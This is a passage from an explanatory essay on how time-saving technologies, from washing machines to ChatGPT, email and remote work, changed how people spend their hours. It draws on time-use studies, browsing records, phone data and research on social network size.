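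Other machines removed work that the housewife had never done much of. In her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*, Cowan argued that men and children had done a large part of the wood chopping, water carrying and rug beating that gas stoves, taps and vacuum cleaners made unnecessary. The household as a whole saved hours, but the housewife did most of the cooking, washing and cleaning that remained.

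New tasks also filled the week. Mothers had fewer children than their own mothers, but magazines and doctors expected them to sterilize bottles, weigh babies daily, plan balanced meals and drive children to lessons. Standards for old tasks rose too. Families who had beaten their rugs outside twice a year began to vacuum them every week.

Rising standards are the part of this account that people cite most often and the hardest part to verify. Cowan called them "a likely possibility, but not something that can be proved," because nobody recorded how often they changed the sheets. She suspected that advertisers had encouraged the change by playing on women's guilt. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has a more favorable explanation. He argues that in the same decades people learned that germs cause disease and that diet affects health, so they had good reason to want cleaner homes and better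 meals. On Mokyr's view the extra hours made children healthier, while on Cowan's many of them went to avoiding embarrassment. Total hours would stay flat under either explanation, so time diaries alone can't show which is right.

### Laundry

*Less Work For Mother?* puts the average time spent on laundry at 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. It estimates that by the 1980s a housewife with an automatic washer and dryer was handling about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. The dates don't quite match, but if ten times the weight took about the same time, the hours needed per pound had fallen by roughly nine tenths. In the terms used for travel, the elasticity of demand e would then be very close to 1.

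Some of the extra weight of laundry reflects higher standards. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed. Housewives began to change both sheets each week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding a fresh one. Teenagers began to change their underwear daily rather than waiting for the weekend.

But some of the extra washing was laundry that households had previously sent out. Suppose a mother washed ten pounds a week at home and sent another ten to a laundry, and her daughter washes a hundred at home. The daughter does ten times as much washing as her mother, but the family has only five times as much clean clothing. A forecaster predicting the daughter's hours could ignore this difference, but it matters a good deal in valuing the washing machine, because part of the household's gain was the laundry bill it no longer paid.

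Laundry time held steady as the electric washer spread, but the six hours did not last either. Ramey found that between 1965 and 1975 the time that married women without jobs spent on laundry and clothing care fell by three hours a week, even after allowing for changes in family size and education. She wonders whether polyester, which needs little ironing, saved more time than the washing machine. *Less Work For Mother?* argues instead that these fabrics enlarged the family wash, because people stopped sending shirts and blouses to the cleaner. Both may be right, since a bigger load that needs little ironing can still take less time.

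### A century of estimates

Vanek's critics objected that farm wives who kept diaries in the 1920s did not represent the whole country. The economist Valerie Ramey set out to correct for this and to include people who were not housewives, since housewives made up only about a fifth of the population. She used the economist Margaret Reid's 1934 definition of home production as "unpaid activities which are carried on, by and for the members" of a household and that paid services or bought goods could replace. By this test, cooking is home production but eating is not. Ramey counted cooking, cleaning, clothing care, looking after children and adults, shopping, household management and related travel. To match the older studies, she left out gardening and playing with children.

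For housewives before 1965, Ramey relied on tables from a 1920s Oregon study. A married woman with no children and at least some high school spent about 44 hours a week on home production. Having a youngest child under a year old added 17 hours, and having one between one and five added 7. Each child also added about two hours, and women who had never attended high school spent six hours more than those who had. Having electricity and plumbing made almost no difference, although with only 442 women in the calculation, Ramey couldn't rule out an effect of three hours or so in either direction.

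She then applied these relationships to census figures on family size and schooling in other years. Her numbers for 1900 are therefore projections, and the gradual fall in housewives' hours before 1960 comes entirely from smaller families and more education, because she assumed that appliances had no effect. Her method predicts 52.5 hours for 1960, close to the 51.8 recorded in the national survey of 1965. When she used the 1965 survey to predict the 1920s, she got 51.8 hours, against a recorded 52.7.

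The table gives her estimates in hours per week. All columns except the last cover people aged 18 to 64.

| Year | Married women without jobs | All women | All men | Women and men | Whole population, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 58.0 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 24.7 | 16.4 |
| 1920 | 55.6 | 44.5 | 3.9 | 23.6 | 16.3 |
| 1940 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 7.7 | 24.9 | 18.5 |
| 1965 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
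| 1975 | 43.5 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| 1985 | 42.4 | 28.4 | 13.9 | 21.3 | 17.0 |
| 2005 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 18.5 |

Over the century, women's weekly housework fell by nearly 18 hours and men's rose by 13. The average per person across the whole population rose by about two hours, partly because the share of children, who do little housework, fell from 40% to 25%. Hours per household fell by 38%, but households became 44% smaller.

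The right-hand column shows only aggregate stability, though it resembles a behavioral budget. The average stayed level because women did less housework, men did more, and the population grew older. These trends didn't have to offset one another, and they didn't always. Between 1965 and 1975, women's hours fell by almost nine a week and men's rose by one, so the average for adults under 65 dropped by four hours, a large change for ten years.

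### What counts as housework

Whether Vanek's total is constant depends on which activities it includes. Ramey compared samples of farm wives and town wives from the 1920s with the housewives in the 1965 survey. The figures are again in hours per week.

| | Farm wives, 1920s | Town wives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
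| Clothing care | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Housework, narrowly defined as food, cleaning and clothes, took farm wives 44.4 hours a week in the 1920s and housewives 32.9 hours in 1965, a fall of about a quarter. Compared with town wives in the 1920s, the fall was about a fifth. Time spent on shopping, driving and looking after people rose by almost the same amount. Clothing care fell by more than four hours a week, even though laundry had stayed near six, which suggests that most of the saving came from buying clothes instead of sewing and mending them.

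Some economists have dismissed the hours spent on family care, driving and household management as "quasi-work." Ramey rejects this because women in surveys from the 1920s and 1985 said they preferred cooking and sewing to family care and household management. It is therefore not clear that housework became more pleasant as time shifted from cooking to driving.

The result can change even more depending on whose hours a researcher counts. Several economists believed that housework had fallen steeply before the 1960s because the economist Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives' hours fell by some 42 a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced Lebergott's starting figure to a 1917 dissertation on sixty Pennsylvania families. The housewives worked 56 hours a week at home, and servants and relatives added another 46, for a total of 102. Lebergott had used the table for the whole household.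 His other source was an invented example in a book by the social reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman.

Hours of housework fell further than housewives' own diaries would show if the household's total includes paid help. Ramey estimates that servants supplied about eight hours a week per American household in 1900 and one hour by 1950. So appliances may have saved labor, much of it work that had been done by maids and laundresses whom households stopped hiring.

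The most direct challenge to Vanek came from Gershuny and Harms (2016) in *Housework now takes much less time*. Vanek had used only the published tables from diaries kept in the 1920s and early 1930s. Gershuny and Harms used the original diaries, many of which had turned up in the US National Archives, and combined them with later diaries to trace rural American women's housework over 85 years. They reject her claim that housework time had not declined.

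Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. Vanek's comparison stopped in the 1960s. Gershuny and Harms include later decades, when, on Ramey's figures, women's housework fell about twice as far as it had between 1900 and 1965. Many more women had jobs by then, and women with jobs do far less housework, so part of the fall among all women reflects their move into paid work. Vanek's finding seems to hold for full-time homemakers up to the mid-1960s, if housework includes child care and shopping. It doesn't hold for cooking, cleaning and clothing care alone, or for women in general after 1965. A forecast based on her 1974 article that housework would stay at 53 hours for another forty years would have been wrong, and the drop had already begun when the article appeared.

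None of these historical comparisons includes data on which women owned which machines. They use the passage of time as a proxy for appliances, though much else changed over those years. Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman avoided this problem in a 2004 study, which Ramey cites, by using a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both people's time and the appliances in their homes. They found that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work and in some cases were associated with more of it. This is good evidence against large savings, but families with the most washing and dirty dishes also have the most reason to buy a machine. If a large family with a dishwasher spends as long in the kitchen as a small family without one, the dishwasher may be saving it a lot of time. Researchers would have to follow the same homes before and after a purchase to separate the machine's effect from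 the family's workload.

### Did appliances send women out to work?

Married women's participation in the American labor force rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argued in *Engines of Liberation* (2005) that appliances made much of the long rise possible. In their model, household machines become cheaper, families buy them, housework takes fewer hours, and wives spend the saved hours on paid work rather than more housework.

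Ramey objects to both the theory and the evidence. In her version of the model, a family uses machines and labor to produce meals and clean clothes. If machines can easily replace labor, a fall in their price moves hours from the home to paid work. If they mostly help a person who still has to be there, as the early washing machines did, cheaper machines can keep more labor at home. In between, when the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is exactly 1, cheaper machines don't change the balance between home and paid hours. The economists Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan traced the result in *Engines of Liberation* to two assumptions, that people can't choose their working hours freely and that each household technology needs labor and machines in fixed proportions.

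In Ramey's data, wages rose about sixtyfold relative to the price of appliances between 1900 and 2005. The ratio of paid to unpaid hours hardly responded, and it fell between 1900 and 1960. She puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.8 but calls the calculation only suggestive, since two series that both rise for a century will look related whatever the cause. Her test also combines men and women, so the shortening of men's working weeks over the same period would have hidden some of the increase in married women's paid work.

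Evidence on individual women is mixed. Cowan noted that middle-class wives were the first to get the new machines in the 1920s but mostly stayed out of paid work, and that the small rise in married women's employment was largely among factory workers, who were less likely to own the machines. In *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation*, Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer (2010) used census records of individual women from 1960 and 1970 and attributed about 40% of the rise in married women's labor force participation during the 1960s to appliances. Because a job makes it easier for a wife to afford a washing machine, owning one could be a result of working rather than a cause. They therefore predicted each married woman's ownership of an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state. This method assumes that states where appliances were common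 were not changing faster for other reasons.

These findings can be reconciled. Even if a washing machine leaves weekly hours unchanged, it can let a woman do the laundry on a weekday evening after work instead of spending all of Monday washing by hand. *Less Work For Mother?* similarly argues that the machines made paid work possible by removing the heaviest labor, but that most wives took jobs because they needed the money. It also credits vaccines and antibiotics, since a child with pneumonia had once needed months of nursing. Stefania Albanesi and Claudia Olivetti point to infant formula. They estimate that breastfeeding takes 14 to 17 hours a week in the first year, close to the 17 extra hours that Ramey found for mothers of babies. The appliance explanation is probably partly right for the 1960s, but it can't account for the whole century.

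### ChatGPT and chores on a screen

Shopping and household management grew more than any other part of housework between the 1920s and 1965. People now do much of it on a computer, along with job hunting, homework and looking up symptoms, and a chatbot can help with it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) is the closest test of what happens to these chores when AI speeds them up. It uses browsing records from 2021 to 2024 for more than 200,000 American households, which Comscore collected from the home computers of people who agreed to be tracked. A language model sorted 160,000 websites by purpose, with Google and Amazon classed as productive, Facebook and Instagram as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

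Simply comparing ChatGPT users with other people would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without the first change causing the second. The researchers needed an instrument, meaning something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but doesn't otherwise affect how its browsing changes. They used the share of each household's browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that was spent on sites where a chatbot could do at least four of the five main activities, such as Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed. They then compared households in the same metropolitan area, income bracket and age bracket, and adjusted for the general topics each household browsed.

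Having about 2.7 times as much of this exposure (one unit on a logarithmic scale) raised a household's chance of having used ChatGPT by the end of 2024 by 1.9 percentage points. It also went with about 2.9% more growth in leisure browsing between 2022 and 2024. If all of that extra browsing came from the additional 1.9% of households that adopted ChatGPT, their own leisure browsing must have grown by a factor of about 4.5 (0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5 on a logarithmic scale).

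The estimates for 42,886 households show browsing time as a multiple of what it would have been without ChatGPT. The approximate 95% ranges follow from the t-statistics in the paper.

| Sites | Estimated multiple | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

The paper's main finding is that leisure browsing rose while time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change. These estimates are imprecise, and the range for productive time runs from a 60% fall to nearly a tripling. The results for shares are firmer. Leisure's share of browsing rose by about 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by about 21.

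Because the method divides by 0.019, it multiplies any error in the comparison about fiftyfold. If more exposed households would have increased their leisure browsing by 1% for an unrelated reason, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be an increase of around 70%. For example, a household that used a lot of homework sites in 2021 might have had a teenager who was spending more time on games by 2024. The researchers looked for such differences and found none in the year before ChatGPT's release, and the gap between households grew mainly in 2024, when adoption also rose. That makes an unrelated cause less likely, although a very small one could still produce an estimate of this size.

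In the half hour around a ChatGPT visit, 80% of browsing time went to productive sites, 25 percentage points more than for similar people who never used it. Adopters spent a smaller share of their time on search engines and news and a larger share on games. This supports the researchers' view that ChatGPT speeds up chores and isn't mainly a new form of entertainment.

### From browsing time to an efficiency gain

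Browsing records don't show how many chores people completed, so Blank and colleagues used a model to infer the gain in efficiency. They first measured how people spend extra time online when bad weather keeps them in. For each 1% increase in total browsing, productive browsing rose by 0.93% and leisure browsing by 1.37%. Leisure browsing had risen by 151 log points (hundredths on the logarithmic scale) among ChatGPT adopters, so productive browsing should have risen by about 102, but it rose by only one. In the model, they attribute the missing 101 log points to faster work, a gain of about 176%. The estimate is lower if ChatGPT also made leisure more efficient, and their preferred range is 76% to 176%. Under other assumptions they tested, it falls as low as 1%.

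In the paper, these figures are "scaled" gains, which measure how much less time people spent on productive sites than the model predicted. *AI's big productivity boost?*, Stanford's account of the study, wrongly describes them as how much more efficiently people did their digital chores. Converting them into speed requires the elasticity of demand for digital chores, which is about 0.84 at the researchers' preferred setting. With that value, the low end of the range implies that chores became about 30 times as fast, and the high end about 500 times. Some single searches may have sped up that much, but shopping, job hunting and homework as a whole can't have done so in 2024. Either the estimated rise in leisure browsing is far too large or the model doesn't describe these households well, so the direction of the effect is more believable than any of the percentages.

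At an elasticity of 0.84, a tool that doubles the speed of digital chores cuts an hour of them to about 54 minutes, because people use most of the gain to do more. The researchers chose this value as the midpoint of a plausible range, and at the bottom of that range the hour would shrink to 48 minutes. So the model that produced the large efficiency figures also treats time for digital chores as close to a fixed budget. The unchanged productive time in the data is consistent with such a budget, but its wide range makes this weak evidence.

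The rise in leisure browsing does not fit a fixed budget of time for home computers. Under such a budget, leisure browsing could grow only if other browsing shrank, but total browsing more than tripled and time on productive sites stayed the same. Since the day still has 24 hours, the extra time must have come from activities that Comscore's data don't cover, which include phone use and everything people do offline. A family that switched from watching videos on a phone or television to watching them on a laptop would appear to have gained leisure time when it had not. ChatGPT may also have shortened chores people used to do elsewhere, such as phoning a travel agent or reading a manual, and they may have spent the time saved online.

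In the Stanford article, Blank interprets the leisure result to mean that people get through tedious tasks more efficiently but don't seem to put the saved time into learning new skills. The browsing records can't show whether people also raised their standards, as Cowan believed housewives did and as employers may do when AI speeds up office work. Someone who used to send five job applications in an evening and now uses ChatGPT to send twenty, each written for the particular job, spends the same time on the same websites as someone ChatGPT didn't help at all.

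## Communication: more messages, similar circles, shorter commutes

Every message takes the recipient's time as well as the sender's. A household that washes ten times as many clothes spends only its own time on them, but an applicant who uses ChatGPT to send twenty letters instead of five gives fifteen more employers a letter to read. A phone call takes the same time for both people, while an email that one person writes in two minutes may take fifty recipients a minute each to read.

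When communication takes less time or money, senders can use up what they save in several ways. They might keep up with more friends, or talk longer to the ones they have. They might send more messages, which others then have to read. Or they might replace some trips with calls and use the travel time for something else.

### Dunbar's number

Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford, proposed the best-known limit on personal contact in the early 1990s. In *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts* (2021), he recalls plotting primates' group size against their brain size and finding that species with larger brains lived in larger groups. When he extended the relationship to humans, he got a group size of about 150. He then looked for human groups of that size and found them in hunter-gatherer communities, and later in Christmas card lists, military units and the English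 villages of the Domesday Book.

Dunbar's figure of 150 refers to the people with whom someone has a meaningful relationship. They form one of several nested layers, each about three times the size of the one inside it, from around five intimate friends up to some 1,500 people whose names we know. The layers make the theory hard to refute by counting, since any number between 5 and 1,500 is within a factor of two of one of them.

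If the limit lies in the brain, it is the strongest kind of budget. Better phones and social networks would let people reach their 150 contacts more easily, but they wouldn't raise the number.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's calculation with more species and with methods that allow for similarities between related species. One method gave average human groups of 69 to 109, depending on the data, with 95% intervals spanning 4 to 520. The other gave 16 to 42, with intervals spanning 2 to 336. The researchers concluded that no particular number can be derived from brain size, and pointed out that Dunbar had estimated an average, which people then quoted as a maximum.

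Dunbar replied that his critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis, here brain size, contains no error, and the fitted line is too flat if it does. He prefers reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both variables. The critics answered in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* that applying this method to their own data gave groups far larger than 150. In 2023 Dunbar and Shultz also argued, in *Four errors and a fallacy*, that primates fall into four groups, or grades, each with its own line that is steeper than a single line through all primates, and that only the apes' line should be used to predict a human value.

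| Analysis | Species | Method | Predicted human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Primates | Generalized least squares | 16 to 42 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Primates | Bayesian | 69 to 109 |
| Dunbar and Shultz | Primates | Ordinary least squares | 82 |
| Dunbar and Shultz | Primates | Reduced major axis | 139 |
| Dunbar and Shultz | Apes' grade only | Ordinary least squares | 152 |
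| The Conversation | Primates | Reduced major axis | 290 |
| The Conversation | Monkeys and apes | Reduced major axis | 404 |

The same method gives 139 on one dataset and 290 on the other, so the choice of regression is only part of the problem. Dunbar and Shultz also object to the wide intervals, saying the critics should have reported the uncertainty around an average instead of the range for individual cases. For the 82 in the table, that narrows the range from 26–251 to 55–120. But each point in these data is the average for one species, and humans are one species that may lie well off the line, so the wide range seems to be the right one. The critics have the stronger argument, and the case for a limit has to rest on records of actual contact.

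Those records don't give a single number either. Dunbar and Shultz report an average of 154 across 24 samples of human networks and communities, with a range of 72 to 250. Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011), in *Modeling Users' Activity on Twitter Networks*, analyzed six months of conversations among 1.7 million Twitter users and concluded that people can maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships, partly because average replies per friend rose until users had about 80 friends and then fell. A later replication on a random sample, *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies*, put that peak at 87. A second measure of the limit, based on how many people users mention, was 71 in the same sample, although earlier work had found 35 to 40. Attention per friend does seem to decline beyond some point, but where that point lies depends on what researchers count.

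### Stable circles in phone records

Phone records are better evidence because they show whom people contact and for how long. In *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction*, Miritello, Lara and colleagues (2013) used 19 months of calls among about 20 million customers of one mobile operator to estimate how many relationships each customer had open at any moment. This is hard to measure because friends may go weeks without calling. The researchers studied the middle seven months and used the six months on either side to check whether ties had already existed and whether they lasted. They counted a tie as old if the two people had called each other before the seven months began, and as lasting if they called again after the seven months ended.

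Over the seven months, the average customer gained about eight ties and lost about eight. Of all the ties in the period, 47% were open throughout, 12.5% ended, 14.5% began and were still open at the end, and 22% both began and ended. The number of open ties therefore barely changed, from 60% of the total at the start to 62% at the end, although many of the people were different. About three quarters of the ties open at the start survived, compared with half in a simulation where every tie was equally likely to end.

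The balance held for individuals too. Customers who gained more ties usually lost more as well. People differed a good deal in how many ties they kept open and how fast they replaced them, and the number of open ties declined with age.

The circle in this study is much smaller than Dunbar's. Over the seven months, customers typically formed three quarters as many new ties as they had open at one time, which implies that the average customer had about eleven open at once. The count leaves out calls to other operators, text messages and people whom customers mostly see in person.

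*Time as a limited resource* (Miritello, Moro and colleagues, 2013), a separate analysis of 9 billion calls over 11 months, examined how people with many contacts divide their time. Total time on the phone rose with the number of contacts but leveled off at around 300. Time per contact was highest among people with about 20 contacts, and those with large networks had weaker ties on average. People who called a lot spread their time about as unevenly as those who called little. If easy calling led people to build up their weaker friendships, the heaviest callers should have spread their time most evenly.

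Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012), in *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, collected 18 months of phone records from 24 students whose circles were sure to change, since all of them left school during that time and 18 went on to university. For each six-month period, they ranked every student's contacts by number of calls and calculated the share that went to each rank, a pattern they called a social signature. The top three contacts received 48% of women's calls and 40% of men's.

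In the second period, an average of 41% of each student's top 20 contacts had not appeared in the records before, yet the division of calls hardly changed. Any ranked list slopes downward, so a steep pattern proves little, and the researchers also compared each student with the others. A student's signature in one period resembled the same student's signature in the next more closely than it resembled those of 82% of the other students. The sample is tiny, but *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* (2018) reports the same persistence in text messages and cites similar results for email and for samples from other countries.

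### What cheaper contact changed

All these studies cover less than two years, and none compares people before and after a new technology. They show that people replace contacts about as fast as they lose them and divide their calls among their contacts by habit, but not what people do when contact becomes much easier.

Miritello and colleagues cite British figures that come closer to a test. Between 2004 and 2009, mobile call minutes rose from 64 billion to 118 billion a year, while landline minutes fell from 163 billion to 113 billion. The total rose only from 227 billion to 231 billion. Over the same period, the number of text messages almost quadrupled, from 26.9 billion to 103.9 billion a year. Once people could call from anywhere, they moved many of their conversations off the landline, and most of the growth in contact came from text messages, which take seconds.

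The number of close friends people report has been less steady over longer periods. Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025) reports that across 30 European and American surveys of more than 57,000 people, the average rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024, mostly around 2008 to 2010. The researchers linked this rise to the spread of social media and smartphones, and to growing political division. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst disputed the link to polarization in a letter, *More social interactions, more polarization?* (2026). An online essay, *The social recession by the numbers*, cites an American survey in which about 12% of people had no close friends, four times the share thirty years earlier. Both findings can be true, since the average can rise while more people have no close friends, but people may not mean the same thing by a close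 friend in every survey and decade.

Americans are getting together on fewer days than in 2015, but for slightly longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 30% of Americans spent some time socializing and communicating on an average day in 2025, down from 38% in 2015. Dividing the population averages by those shares gives about 117 minutes per participant in 2025, up from 108 in 2015.

On this evidence, as contact became easier, people mostly sent more and lighter messages. The few people someone called most kept receiving the same share of that person's calls, even when the people in that group changed. This pattern is useful, but it only describes how people divide their attention, and the total time they give each other isn't fixed.

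### Email and the reader's time

A caller has to stay on the line for the length of the call, which limits how many people anyone can phone. Email removed that limit. Suppose an employee spends 10 minutes a day writing one notice to 50 colleagues, who each take a minute to read it, for a total of 50 minutes. If an AI assistant cuts the writing to two minutes and the employee then sends five notices a day, the writer still spends 10 minutes, as a behavioral budget predicts, but the readers' total rises to 250 minutes.

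People can cope with more messages by reading less. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) studied 16 billion emails sent and received by 2 million Yahoo Mail users over several months. On days when people received more mail, they answered more messages in total but a smaller fraction of them, and their replies were shorter and sometimes faster. Younger users mainly shortened their replies, and older users mainly left more messages unanswered. Half of the replies between regular correspondents had 43 words or fewer, and the most common length was five words.

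People would behave this way if they had limited time for email and spread it over more messages. The researchers counted messages and words but did not have data on time spent. Some incoming mail was also advertising that nobody would answer, so they repeated the analysis of load using only mail from known contacts.

Ten years later, workers receive a heavy load of messages. Microsoft's *Breaking down infinite workday* uses records from its office software up to February 2025. The average worker received 153 chat messages per weekday and 117 emails a day, most of them skimmed in under a minute. At a full minute each, the emails alone would take almost two hours. Messages to more than 20 people had increased by 7% in a year, while one-to-one threads had fallen by 5%, so the growth was in emails that take up the most reading time for each minute spent writing.

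Microsoft sells AI as a remedy for this overload. Its widely quoted finding that a meeting, email or chat message interrupts employees every two minutes applies only to the 20% of users who receive the most of them. In one large field experiment, workers spent less time on email once they had an AI assistant, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when everyone who writes to them has one too.

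### Job applications and papers written with AI

AI's effect is easier to see on messages that once took hours to write, such as job applications. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI isn't the only possible cause, since a weak job market also makes people apply for more jobs, and LinkedIn has made applying easier in other ways. The time recruiters have to read applications didn't rise by as much.

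When writing takes little effort, readers also lose information about the writer. A carefully tailored letter used to show that the applicant wanted this particular job and could write. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert used hiring data from the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com to show that employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterward. They then simulated a market in which letters carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

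Academic reviewing has the same problem, and its readers are volunteers. The machine learning conference NeurIPS received 15,671 submissions in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. If each paper gets four reviews and each review takes three hours, the 5,900 extra papers require about 71,000 hours of work. The field was growing fast before ChatGPT, so AI writing accounts for only part of the rise. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, provides better evidence by tracking individual researchers. Those who appeared to have started using language models then posted between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and background. Polished prose used to indicate a better paper, but it no longer did among the AI-assisted manuscripts.

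Institutions have begun to limit submissions. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Reviewers are using AI as well. Nature reported in November 2025 that a detection company, Pangram Labs, had classified about a fifth of the reviews for another machine learning conference, ICLR 2026, as fully AI-generated. If that is roughly right, some reviewing now also takes very little human time, and the reviews are less valuable as a result.

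Applicants and researchers used most of the time they saved to send more, which left recruiters and reviewers with more to read. A survey of the writers' time alone would not measure this. In the worst case, everyone sends twice as much, the number of jobs and grants stays the same, and the only lasting change is the extra reading.

### Does a call replace a trip?

Patricia Mokhtarian, who co-wrote the review of travel time studies, gave the standard case against early forecasts that telecommuting would replace the journey to work in *Telecommunications and Travel* (2003). Communication can substitute for travel, as when a video meeting saves a flight, but it can also be a complement, meaning that more communication brings more travel. Friends who keep in touch by phone have more reason to visit. A firm that can supervise a distant branch by phone is more likely to open one, and its managers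 then fly out to see it. Someone who works from home may also use the time saved to drive to the gym, or move farther from the office.

Mokhtarian found that short studies of a single use of communication technology, such as telecommuting, usually found that it replaced travel, while broader and longer studies found communication and travel growing together. She called the evidence for overall complementarity substantial but not definitive, and the evidence for overall substitution close to nonexistent. But richer people both call and travel more, so in the long studies the two can rise together without either causing the other.

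The pandemic was a much stronger test because it made millions of people work from home for reasons unrelated to how they felt about commuting, and many continued to do so. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 35% of employed people did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked in 2025. The share was 51% among those with a bachelor's degree and 19% among those whose education ended with high school.

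The 35% overstates how many people avoided a commute, because it includes people who spent the day in the office and answered email after dinner. In the same survey, 70% of employed people did some or all of their work at their workplace, so at most 30% could have skipped the trip. Some of those worked on the road or at a customer's site.

For *Time Savings When Working from Home* (2023), Cevat Aksoy and colleagues surveyed workers in 27 countries. Working from home saved them an average of 72 minutes of commuting a day. Respondents said they spent 40% of this time (29 minutes) on their jobs, 34% (24 minutes) on leisure and 11% (8 minutes) on caring for others, which left 11 minutes for everything else. People with children spent a larger share on caregiving.

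These shares come from people's own estimates, and some may have exaggerated the extra work in a period when many employers wanted them back in the office. Even so, people seem to have spent more of the saved time on paid work than on any other activity. An employee whose official hours stay the same but who works 29 minutes more has in effect shared the saved time with the employer.

Commuters in the Twin Cities used little of the time they saved for other travel, and their daily travel fell by 36 minutes between 2019 and 2023. In England, Department for Transport figures suggest that walks partly replaced commutes. The average person made 20% fewer commuting trips in 2025 than in 2019 (about 28 fewer a year) and covered 19% fewer commuting miles (about 240 fewer). Over the same period, walking-only trips rose by 31%, or about 19 a year, and their distance rose by 27 miles.

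Walking those 27 miles at 3 miles an hour takes nine hours a year, while commuting the lost 240 miles at the average speed of all English travel in 2019 would take about 14. Walks may therefore have replaced more than half of the lost commuting time, which would help explain why total travel time in England fell by only 2% between 2019 and 2024. The survey's change to digital diaries in 2025 makes the walking figure less certain, although it seems to have had little effect on the commuting figure. It is also unclear whether the people who walk more are the ones who stopped commuting, since people in their sixties take the most walks and walking has increased in every age group.

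Moving house is a slower adjustment. People took decades to move far enough out to use up the time that cars saved. In *The New Geography of Labor Markets* (2025), Mert Akan and colleagues matched American employees' home addresses to their employers' worksites. The average distance between home and worksite rose from 15 miles in 2019 to 26 miles in 2023. Among people hired after March 2020, 12% lived at least 50 miles from their employer, three times the share before the pandemic. A minority who live very far away can raise an average a lot, so the typical employee's distance probably grew much less.

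For people who moved farther from the office, whether they commute fewer miles depends on how often they go in. Someone who lives 15 miles away and goes in five days a week travels 150 miles a week. From 26 miles away, two office days a week take 104 miles and three take 156, slightly more than the original commute. In England, the average commuting trip was about 9 miles in both 2019 and 2025, and people there have so far mostly made the same journey less often.

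## Media attention: hours of viewing and AI-generated content

Email moved much of the burden of a message onto its readers, and the same is true of everything people read, watch or hear. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage. Simon compared information to his neighbors' pet rabbits, which had bred and made lettuce scarce. Information uses up attention in the same way, so most of the burden falls on the people who receive it. He suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. For someone who values an hour at $30, a $4 paper that takes an hour to read costs $34.

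In the cases so far, a faster tool cut t, the time per unit, in the formula H = t × q. AI cuts the time it takes to make a song, but a three-minute song still takes three minutes to hear. If t stays the same and the hours H are fixed, the number of songs people hear, q, can't rise, however many exist.

Suppose listeners spend a million hours a day on 100,000 songs, so the average song gets ten hours. If the number of songs grows tenfold and total listening stays the same, the average falls to one hour, whether or not anyone likes the new songs. If listeners ignore the 900,000 new songs, the old ones still average ten hours each. If they choose at random, the new songs take 90% of the listening and the old ones average one hour each. So a musician can't tell from the fixed total how much listening the old songs will lose.

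### Television and total leisure

Americans spend more of their leisure time watching television than doing anything else, but the amount has varied. The blog Purple Motes puts the average adult's viewing at 16 hours a week in 1995 and 20 in 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026) gives 2.61 hours a day for 2025, or about 18 a week, though this average includes teenagers.

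Television viewing grew partly because people gained leisure time. Kiplinger's *Relax a Little*, an interview on how Americans use their time, says television took up roughly two thirds of the leisure gained since 1965. Economists disagree about the size of that gain. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst estimated that men had gained 6 to 9 hours a week and women 4 to 8. Ramey (2007), in *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased*, objected that they had sorted activities inconsistently across surveys and had counted as leisure some that people don't much enjoy. Her corrected gains were 1 to 4 hours for men and 3 to 5 for women.

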